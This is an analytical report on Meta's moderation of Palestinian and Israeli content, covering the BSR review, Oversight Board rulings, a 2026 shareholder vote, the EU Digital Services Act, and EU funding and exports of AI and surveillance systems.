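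BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and right to non-discrimination. Meta over-enforced its rules more in Arabic and under-enforced them more in Hebrew. It had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. Meta also missed praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis, and wrongly removed some Israeli posts.

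BSR measured wrongful removals per user, so its Arabic finding does not by itself show that decisions about Arabic posts were more often wrong. Suppose that 10% of removals are wrong in both languages, but Meta removes five posts for every thousand Arabic speakers and one for every thousand Hebrew speakers. Arabic speakers would then experience five times as many wrongful removals per person, even though the error rate is the same. BSR had no figures on how often people broke the rules in each language, so it could not say how much of the gap came from differences in rule-breaking. It did think that Meta's software was probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects, partly because the software learned from the decisions of reviewers who did not know the dialect.

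BSR also explained how Meta came to confuse Al-Aqsa Mosque with an armed group. A worker at an outside contractor had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Instagram users searching for news of the mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, could no longer find posts under that hashtag.

BSR found no evidence that Meta or its employees intended to harm any group, but it did find "various instances of unintentional bias", of which the DOI policy was the main example. Meta has to follow US law on support for terrorist organisations, and the official lists focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Hamas, a listed group, also governed Gaza, and Meta made no exception for praising such a group as a government. Gazans could therefore break the rule by thanking the authorities for repairing a road, a risk Israelis did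 not face.

BSR relied on what Meta gave it, so it cannot rule out intent, but it had internal material that 7amleh's user reports lack.

### What Meta did with the recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its reply, Meta (2022) accepted ten, accepted four in part, promised to assess six and refused one. It added that publishing the reply did not mean it agreed with any of BSR's findings. In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that it had "fully implemented" 16. These six show the range:

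| BSR's recommendation | Meta's reply, September 2022 | Position, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Have working Hebrew classifiers | Accepted, with one already launched | Implemented |
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | To be assessed | Implemented in November 2024 |
| Publish the number of government reports made under Meta's own rules | Accepted | In progress |
| Tell users how a post broke a rule, not just which rule | Accepted in part | Dropped |
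| Count hate speech by target, such as antisemitic or anti-Arab | To be assessed | Dropped |
| Fund research on how counterterrorism law applies to platforms | Refused | Refused |

The total of 16 is generous. Four of them cover work Meta says it was already doing before BSR reported, which Meta (2024) still listed under "no further updates". Meta also defines a recommendation as complete when it has carried out its own commitment "in full or partial" form, which may be less than BSR asked for. It counts the Hebrew classifier as done, although the Wall Street Journal reported that it was not running on Instagram comments in October 2023.

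The dialect system is an improvement that addresses a weakness BSR had identified as a likely cause of wrongful removals. Meta's most obvious failure is in reporting government requests. In 2021 it promised five separate counts for each country, and in December 2025 it was still working out how to record them.

### Why 7amleh wants another audit

Human rights groups commended the release of the BSR review in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022). The review gave Nashif an outside examination with public conclusions, but not the audit he had asked for. BSR did not publish error rates, a list of dangerous groups or a count of Israeli requests. It judged that Meta's data did not meet the standard for detailed publication, and the review ends with a disclaimer warning readers not to treat it as "an audit, certification, or any form of qualification".

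Civil society groups grew impatient with Meta's follow-up. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) reproduces a coalition's October 2024 letter to Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, about the company's "insufficient action". After Meta published its next human rights report, 7amleh's *Digital Rights Weekly Update* (2026) called such reporting "compliance theater".

The best reason for a new audit is that the old one covers nothing after May 2021. Since then, Meta has lowered its thresholds for automatic removal during a war and rewritten its rules on two contested words. In January 2025, it also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and limited automatic enforcement to more serious violations. The Oversight Board complained in April 2025 that Meta had announced the January changes hastily, and called on the company to assess their effect on human rights and publish the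 findings.

The kinds of errors BSR described have continued. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) concluded that Meta had not delivered on its commitments and that the problem had worsened. In July 2024 Human Rights Watch posted a video with an Arabic caption accusing Hamas-led groups of war crimes, and Meta's software removed the post under the DOI policy. Formal appeals failed, and only an informal intervention got it restored, according to Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Oversight Board Rules 'From the River to the Sea' Isn't Hate Speech*.

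### The word "shaheed"

"Shaheed" is usually translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it in mourning for people who died in many other ways. For years Meta removed posts that used the word to refer to anyone on the DOI list, because it treated this as praise. In February 2023 Meta asked the Board whether to continue. The Board delayed its answer after the October 7 attack to take account of the war, and published it on 26 March 2024.

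The Board found Meta's approach "overbroad" (MediaNama, 2024). According to SMEX (2024), a Lebanese digital rights group that had submitted comments, the Board chose the most lenient of three options Meta had offered. Under this option, users could call a listed person "shaheed" as long as the post contained no praise and no signal of violence. That July, Meta accepted the main recommendations and ended the blanket ban.

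Cristiano reports that cases involving the word "decreased significantly" after the change, and credits the change to advocacy by 7amleh and others. The word appeared in only 17 of 7amleh's 3,520 cases over five years, and Meta had applied the DOI policy in 12 of the 14 where the researchers could identify a rule. Even if all 17 came before the change, that is about five a year. A fall from so few cases is consistent with a better rule, but it cannot confirm "the scale of the earlier problem", as Cristiano claims it does. Meta's admission to the Board that it might be over-enforcing against large amounts of speech is much better evidence of the scale.

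### "From the river to the sea"

In September 2024 the Board ruled on three Facebook posts containing the phrase "from the river to the sea," which refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean. Users who wanted the posts taken down had appealed to the Board. About 8 million people had viewed the most popular post, an image of fruit floating on the sea that spelled out the phrase, and 937 users had reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024).

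Meta had left all three posts up, and the Board agreed. The majority found signs of solidarity with Palestinians in them but "no language calling for violence or exclusion", as Axios' *Meta oversight board rules pro-Palestinian phrase not hate speech violation* reported. The phrase alone did not break Meta's rules, though Meta could still remove it when a user combined it with hateful language.

A minority of members wanted Meta to ban the phrase unless there were clear signals that the user was not glorifying Hamas. A post with no explanation would therefore have been presumed to support terrorism. The Board had rejected much the same presumption for "shaheed" six months earlier.

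Still, there were arguments for the minority's position. In a comment to the Board, David Litman of the Committee for Accuracy in Middle East Reporting and Analysis (CAMERA), a pro-Israel media watchdog, wrote that the phrase became prominent through Hamas, which still uses it to call for Israel's destruction. He argued that a ban would do activists little harm because they had plenty of other slogans. Luke Akehurst of We Believe in Israel argued that a single Palestinian state across the whole territory would mean the end of Israel, and that Israel would not dissolve itself without violence.

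Akehurst's argument explains why many Israelis and Jews hear the phrase as a threat, but it does not establish that everyone who uses it means it as one. Some of the other commenters understood it as a call for one state with equal rights. Litman's point about other slogans is too broad, since a regulator could use it to ban those slogans one by one.

### The case that Meta removes too little

Critics on this side say Meta's main failure is leaving hatred of Jews and praise of terrorism online. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that the looser rule on the word could spread pro-terror content, and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its remaining rules. BSR's review partly supports these critics. Groups that track antisemitism had found clear violations that Meta missed in May 2021, although BSR could not verify their data. BSR also judged that Meta's moderators lacked the cultural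 knowledge to recognise some antisemitic posts, including in smaller European languages.

They also argue that people who attack "Zionists" often mean Jews, and that changing one word should not exempt a post from the hate speech rule. Meta largely accepted this in July 2024, after consulting 145 outside parties. It now removes posts that use "Zionists" to mean Jews or Israelis and compare them to something subhuman, call for harm to them or deny their existence.

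7amleh answers that Zionism is a political ideology and that Meta risks treating criticism of it as hatred of a people. Cristiano writes that the rule can lead Meta to remove such criticism even when Jewish organisations or Israelis post it, while Meta still fails to deal with incitement against Palestinians. This is a stronger objection to the enforcement than to the rule, which as worded lets users attack the ideology as harshly as they like. But Meta has to decide whom a user means by "Zionists", and its record with "shaheed" gives little reason to trust its judgement. Meta would address 7amleh's evidence better by publishing the error rate for this rule than by reversing it, as 7amleh demands.

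Both sides could be right, because Meta could be missing both antisemitism and anti-Palestinian hatred. Counting hate speech by target would test both claims. BSR recommended such a count, but Meta dropped it, citing limited resources and other priorities.

### The shareholder vote of May 2026

The Board could not order an audit, so 7amleh turned to Meta's shareholders and worked with them on Proposal 7 for the annual meeting on 27 May 2026. The proposal asked Meta's directors to publish a report on how well the company's human rights due diligence addresses moderation failures in conflict areas, especially Gaza.

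Azzad Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) set out the case for investors. Azzad, an investment firm in Virginia, pointed out that BSR had covered only May 2021 and that Meta had stopped its progress reports. It also warned of legal costs, since Rohingya refugees are suing Meta in Britain over its role in Myanmar. Azzad's legal argument was weaker because it said the International Court of Justice's preliminary ruling on Gaza required action from "all stakeholders, including Meta", when the court's order was addressed to Israel.

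Palestinian journalist Faten Elwan presented the proposal and described her own suspension from Instagram. Meta's directors had recommended voting against all ten shareholder proposals, including this one, in the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Management pointed to the due diligence it already does, according to 7amleh's *Meta Investors Call for Accountability on Alleged Human Rights Violations* (2026).

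The proposal lost by about 4.73 billion votes to 206 million, winning 4.2% of the votes cast for or against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). 7amleh blamed Meta's share structure. Shares in one class carry ten votes each and account for about 61% of all votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all of them, so no proposal can pass if he opposes it.

But Proposal 7 also had little support among shareholders other than Zuckerberg. In *Meta AGM Results*, the newsletter corpgov recalculated the votes without his shares, assuming he had voted them all against. Proposal 7 then gets 13.6%. By the same method, a proposal to give every share one vote gets 85.2%, so other shareholders were willing to oppose management on some questions. A rival proposal for a report on antisemitism and other hate also did better than Proposal 7, with 21.3%.

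In the statement that 7amleh and Azzad issued afterwards, Nashif said that Meta "continues to operate under biased policies" that disproportionately harm Palestinians. He contrasted suspended Palestinian journalists with settler groups that earn money from the platform, but did not discuss the result.

7amleh put more emphasis on the support from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, which manages the state's wealth fund, though 7amleh called it "one of the largest private investors in the world". NBIM, the bank's investment arm, voted for Proposal 7 against management's advice. It also voted for the antisemitism report, and explained both votes by saying that it may support a well-founded request when a company's disclosure does not meet its needs as a financial investor.

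## The EU Digital Services Act and Europe's AI exports

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires Meta to publish some of the moderation figures that the Oversight Board and the company's shareholders could only request. The DSA sets duties for online platforms, and the heaviest apply to "very large" ones with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The rules for the first very large platforms took effect in late August 2023, six weeks before the Hamas attack.

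Several of the duties resemble what Nashif and 7amleh want from Meta:

| What they want | Closest duty in the DSA | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for removals, and notice of demotion | Explain each removal, demotion or suspension to the user, including any use of software (Article 17) | Users in the EU |
| Error rates for automated moderation | Publish indicators of accuracy and possible error rates (Articles 15 and 42) | Breakdown only by official EU language |
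| Israeli government requests | Publish the number of orders from EU member states (Article 15) | No separate count for Israel |
| Lists of dangerous groups | Explain content rules in clear language (Article 14) | No explicit duty to publish lists |
| Independent audit | Pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37) | Tests compliance with the DSA, not bias against Palestinians |
| Human rights due diligence | Assess systemic risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights, and reduce them (Articles 34 and 35) | Risks in the EU |
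| Outside scrutiny | Give qualified researchers access to data (Article 40) | Research on risks in the EU |

A platform that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Article 74).

The limit on languages matters most for Palestinians. Neither Arabic nor Hebrew is among the EU's 24 official languages, so Meta could comply in full without disclosing how often its software makes mistakes in Arabic.

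### What a user can claim

Suppose a journalist in Brussels posts a Hamas statement about a ceasefire on Instagram, without comment, and Meta removes it under the DOI policy.

Meta first has to send the journalist a statement of reasons. The statement must name the rule, describe the facts Meta relied on, and disclose whether software found the post or decided to remove it. Meta must also disclose whether it acted on a report of illegal content, but it has to identify who sent it only where strictly necessary, so the journalist might never learn whether an Israeli official reported the post.

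The journalist then has at least six months to complain to Meta, free of charge (Article 20). Meta must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the post broke no rule, and it may not use software alone to decide the complaint. The software-only appeal in the Al-Shifa case would have broken the law if the user had been in the EU.

If Meta refuses, the journalist can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator (Article 21). The body charges the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. But the body normally has 90 days to decide, which is too slow for news, and its decision does not bind Meta. The journalist has to go to court for a binding order, and can do so at any stage. The journalist can also complain to the national regulator that Meta broke the DSA (Article 53), though the regulator enforces the law and does not rule on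 single posts.

A user in Gaza has none of these rights, because the DSA covers services offered to people located or established in the EU (Article 2), whatever their nationality. A Palestinian student in Paris can therefore use the whole procedure, while a French aid worker in Gaza probably cannot.

In *Palestinian Digital Rights and the Extraterritorial Impact* (2024), a position paper for 7amleh, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal rightly says that complainants need not be EU nationals. The paper adds that organisations outside the EU may represent them. This is doubtful, because Article 86 guarantees representation only by non-profit groups constituted under a member state's law, although national law may allow others.

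People in Gaza may still be able to report posts, since Article 16 opens the reporting channel to "any individual or entity". They could in principle report a Hebrew post as incitement that is illegal in Germany, but Meta might then block it only there. If someone in Europe reposts a video from Gaza and the platform removes it, that person can appeal. A successful appeal may expose a mistake that also affects the original post.

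### Useful tools and political pressure

7amleh wants people to use the DSA but worries about how the EU will enforce it. Domínguez de Olazábal, then 7amleh's EU advocacy officer, urges civil society groups to file complaints, apply for researchers' access to data and contribute evidence to risk assessments. Most of the paper, though, warns that enforcement can push platforms to remove lawful speech about Palestine.

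Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a platform is not liable for an illegal post it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it learns of the post and fails to act quickly. It usually risks much less by wrongly removing a lawful post, so a cautious company will delete when in doubt.

National law partly determines what counts as illegal, and member states define hate speech differently. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that authorities will rely on the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, a non-binding text whose examples include some criticism of Israel.

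Platforms also tend to check a reported post against their own rules before they consider the law. If Meta decides that a post reported in France breaks its DOI policy, it may remove the post worldwide instead of blocking it only in France. Pressure from a European authority could therefore affect a user in Gaza who has no right to complain under European law.

The DSA offers some protection against this. It forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post (Article 8), and it requires platforms to consider freedom of expression when they enforce their own rules (Article 14). But platforms are already under pressure to delete a post before its author can invoke these protections, which happens only after the post is removed.

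Trusted flaggers are another concern. Platforms must give priority to these organisations' reports of illegal content (Article 22). National regulators appoint them for their expertise and independence from platforms, and can suspend them if they send too many poor reports. Police units can qualify, but Israel's Cyber Unit cannot, because applicants must be established in a member state. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that the Cyber Unit will ask European authorities to report posts on its behalf, but gives no example. The paper recommends that regulators also appoint groups with knowledge of the Palestinian context.

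### Breton's letters

Within days of the Hamas attack, Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the DSA, warned X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube about illegal content and disinformation. He posted his letters to them on his social media accounts between 10 and 13 October 2023, and gave all but YouTube 24 hours to respond.

According to *As Israel and Hamas go to war* by DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, Breton's letters did not seem to have a basis in DSA procedure. He used the language of the law but set a deadline of his own. The Commission can formally demand information under Article 67, and did so with X on 12 October and with Meta and TikTok a week later.

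In an open letter, ARTICLE 19, Access Now and 28 partner organisations objected that disinformation is not automatically illegal, that the DSA sets no 24-hour deadline, and that it requires very large platforms to manage systemic risks, not just delete posts quickly. According to ARTICLE 19's *Response to Commissioner Breton on civil society calls*, Breton replied that the law distinguishes illegal from harmful content and requires full respect for fundamental rights. ARTICLE 19 and Access Now welcomed this, but warned that demanding a response within 24 hours while mentioning sanctions could still make platforms heavy-handed.

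Their criticism of the letters is convincing, but the Commission had to act. It supervises very large platforms, and in October 2023 real, fake and recycled videos of the violence were spreading on them. X had recently dismantled its trust and safety team. Posts that incite terrorism or hatred of Jews can be illegal in the EU, and platforms must deal with reports of them promptly. Breton also asked for measures against disinformation to be "proportionate".

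7amleh wanted quick removals too, as in its appeal to Telegram that month. Its better argument is that the Commission was selective. In a parliamentary debate on 18 October, Commission vice-president Věra Jourová spoke of terrorists and antisemitic content on platforms. Domínguez de Olazábal (2023) complained in *The Digital Services Act and Palestinian Digital Rights* that Jourová did not mention incitement against Palestinians.

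### Did the DSA cause removals?

In that November 2023 article, Domínguez de Olazábal wrote that the emphasis on speed "has resulted in" the unjust removal of legitimate content. The 2024 paper concludes more cautiously that enforcement "may, and seemingly has," contributed to violations of Palestinian digital rights.

The main evidence is 127 reports to 7or from users in Europe between 7 October 2023 and late January 2024. The paper notes that 7or did not let users say they were in Europe until the first week of October 2023, and that the reports come only from people who knew about the database. The first limitation is especially serious because, without an earlier figure for comparison, the reports cannot show whether removals in Europe rose after the DSA took effect or after Breton's letters.

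The paper also cites Human Rights Watch, which found more than 100 cases in 16 EU countries. But those were about a tenth of the cases it collected from more than 60 countries, and the rest came from places where the DSA does not apply. If similar posts disappeared in Europe and elsewhere, Meta's global rules and software are a more likely explanation than the DSA. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that platforms' global policies were part of the cause.

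Some of the proposed mechanisms also don't fit the timeline well. Member states had until 17 February 2024 to designate the regulators who appoint trusted flaggers, so the scheme can hardly explain removals in autumn 2023. Germany's federal police issued 249 removal orders between 7 October and the end of 2023, but under a separate EU regulation on terrorist content, which gives platforms one hour to comply.

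The reports show that people in the EU complained of wrongful removals, but not that the DSA caused the removals. The argument about incentives remains plausible, and the DSA provides a way to test part of it. Article 24 requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database. Researchers could use it to compare how often a platform cited the law and how often it cited its own rules in the weeks before and after the letters. The effect of a possible fine would be harder to detect, since a platform trying to avoid one could apply its own rules more strictly.

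### Where enforcement stands

The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta did not give researchers adequate access to public data, made illegal content too hard to report, and did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta disagreed that it had broken the law, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*.

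Two of the three problems now have a remedy. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will reach the reporting form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that people who appeal will get a text box to explain their case and may attach up to three files.

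This helps the journalist in Brussels, who could explain that the post reported a Hamas statement without praising the group. But Meta promised it only to users in the EU, and the improved form may not lead to better decisions.

The commitments do not cover researchers' access to data. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that the Commission is also still investigating disinformation, misleading advertising, the lack of a good tool for monitoring elections, and the visibility of political content. The investigation into political content could matter a great deal to 7amleh, which wants Meta to tell users when it demotes their posts.

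Other findings against Meta in 2026 have little to do with Palestine. In April the European Commission (2026) objected that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off its platforms, and in July it criticised addictive features such as infinite scroll. On 3 December it added a finding on scam advertisements, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). All three findings were preliminary and can lead to a fine only after Meta has had a chance to reply.

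The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over illegal content after the Hamas attack. Two years later it fined X €120 million for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. When it announced the fine, it had not yet decided the part of the case about illegal content.

### The AI that Europe funds and exports

The DSA applies to American companies because they serve people in Europe. Nashif's most recent complaint about the EU concerns the reverse case, in which European companies and public funds supply governments elsewhere. In *Research reveals that EU AI rules stop at its borders*, an article for the media network Global Voices, Nashif (2026) wrote that Europe's rules do not "follow the technology when it crosses a border". He based the article on 7amleh's *How EU Funding and Exports of High-risk AI Systems*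 (2026), a desk study with two expert interviews, published that March.

Nashif names four laws. He is right about the first, the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" ones such as facial recognition. It covers systems sold or used in the EU, and foreign systems whose output is used there (Article 2). It doesn't cover a European company that sells a system only outside the EU, even if the system would be illegal within the EU.

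Nashif wants the Act extended to exports. That could affect sales of products like the Dutch-made surveillance cameras that Amnesty International found in occupied East Jerusalem. It would not affect the AI targeting systems in Gaza that he also describes, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. He also does not identify any of those targeting systems as a European export.

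The second law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires large companies to look for and address harm to human rights. Nashif objects that the European Parliament raised the law's threshold to 5,000 employees in November 2025. That vote only set Parliament's negotiating position, but the final amendment, adopted in February 2026, also raised the threshold from 1,000 employees to 5,000. It raised the turnover threshold from €450 million to €1.5 billion and delayed the duties until July 2029.

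The directive covers a company's suppliers much more fully than its customers, which is a larger gap than its size threshold. After a sale, it mainly covers distribution, transport and storage, and it excludes even these for export-controlled goods once a government has approved the export. Lowering the threshold alone would therefore not make a camera manufacturer examine how a foreign police force uses its cameras. Nashif's request for binding due diligence on all exports of AI and dual-use technology, whatever the company's size, would require a broader duty.

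The EU controls exports through the Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Under Article 5, a government can require a licence to export surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations, and an exporter that becomes aware of such a use must notify the authorities. 7amleh objects that the regulation does not define "serious", does not require full human rights due diligence, and depends on each government's willingness to act. Article 5 also covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it may not apply to an ordinary security camera. 7amleh's claim that new controls need unanimity is too broad, because a single government can require a licence from its own exporters.

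The DSA is the fourth law on Nashif's list, but he does not say what is wrong with it. 7amleh criticizes it in a 2024 paper, calling for risk assessments to include people outside the EU and people who don't use the platform.

Nashif also follows the money. Some of his examples are less direct than they sound:

- The European Defence Fund gave at least €15 million to Intracom Defense, a Greek company, after the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries bought it in 2023. This is the clearest case, because the Israeli company owns 94.5% of it.
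- Nashif writes that Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funded the drone maker Xtend, which later won a contract to supply assault drones to the Israeli military. 7amleh's study gives the sum as €50,000 and the year as 2020, before Horizon Europe began, so the money presumably came from its predecessor.
- The European Investment Fund committed €21.2 million to a fund that invested in 21 others, one of which invested in the spyware company Paragon. Nobody has established how much reached Paragon.
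- The EU border agency Frontex awarded €100 million in drone contracts in 2020. Nashif attributes all of it to two Israeli companies, but according to the study Airbus shared half of the total with one of them.

He also writes that the International Court of Justice found "plausible acts of genocide". The court's January 2024 order found that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, but did not decide whether Israel was committing it.

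The argument is least documented on EU funding for border control in North Africa and Lebanon. 7amleh says the EU discloses little about the equipment it funds, and concludes only that some of it is likely to use AI. Nashif asks for independent, public human rights assessments before the EU signs such agreements. The EU Ombudsman gave this request some support in 2024, criticising the Commission for not publishing its assessment of human rights in Tunisia before a 2023 deal. The Commission refused to publish even a summary, calling the contents confidential.

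### What the EU has answered

Left-wing members of the European Parliament have raised several of these cases with the Commission. In its reply about Intracom, the Commission said that safeguards prevent the company's Israeli parent from accessing sensitive information. It added that it may audit projects for up to five years after the final payment, but did not say how often it does so.

The Commission maintains that Horizon Europe funds only civilian work. The Irish Times (2025) reported that Israeli organisations had received €1.1 billion since 2021, and that defence companies may take part if their project is exclusively civilian. But in an answer in October 2025, the Commission acknowledged that the results of civilian projects may later have military uses. It also wrote in that answer, which Nashif dates to September, that it had concluded that Israel was violating human rights and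 humanitarian law.

In July 2025, the Commission proposed partially suspending Israel from Horizon Europe. The suspension would affect start-ups and small businesses working on technologies such as drones, cybersecurity and AI. The proposal needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. It still lacked those votes when Nashif's article appeared in April 2026.
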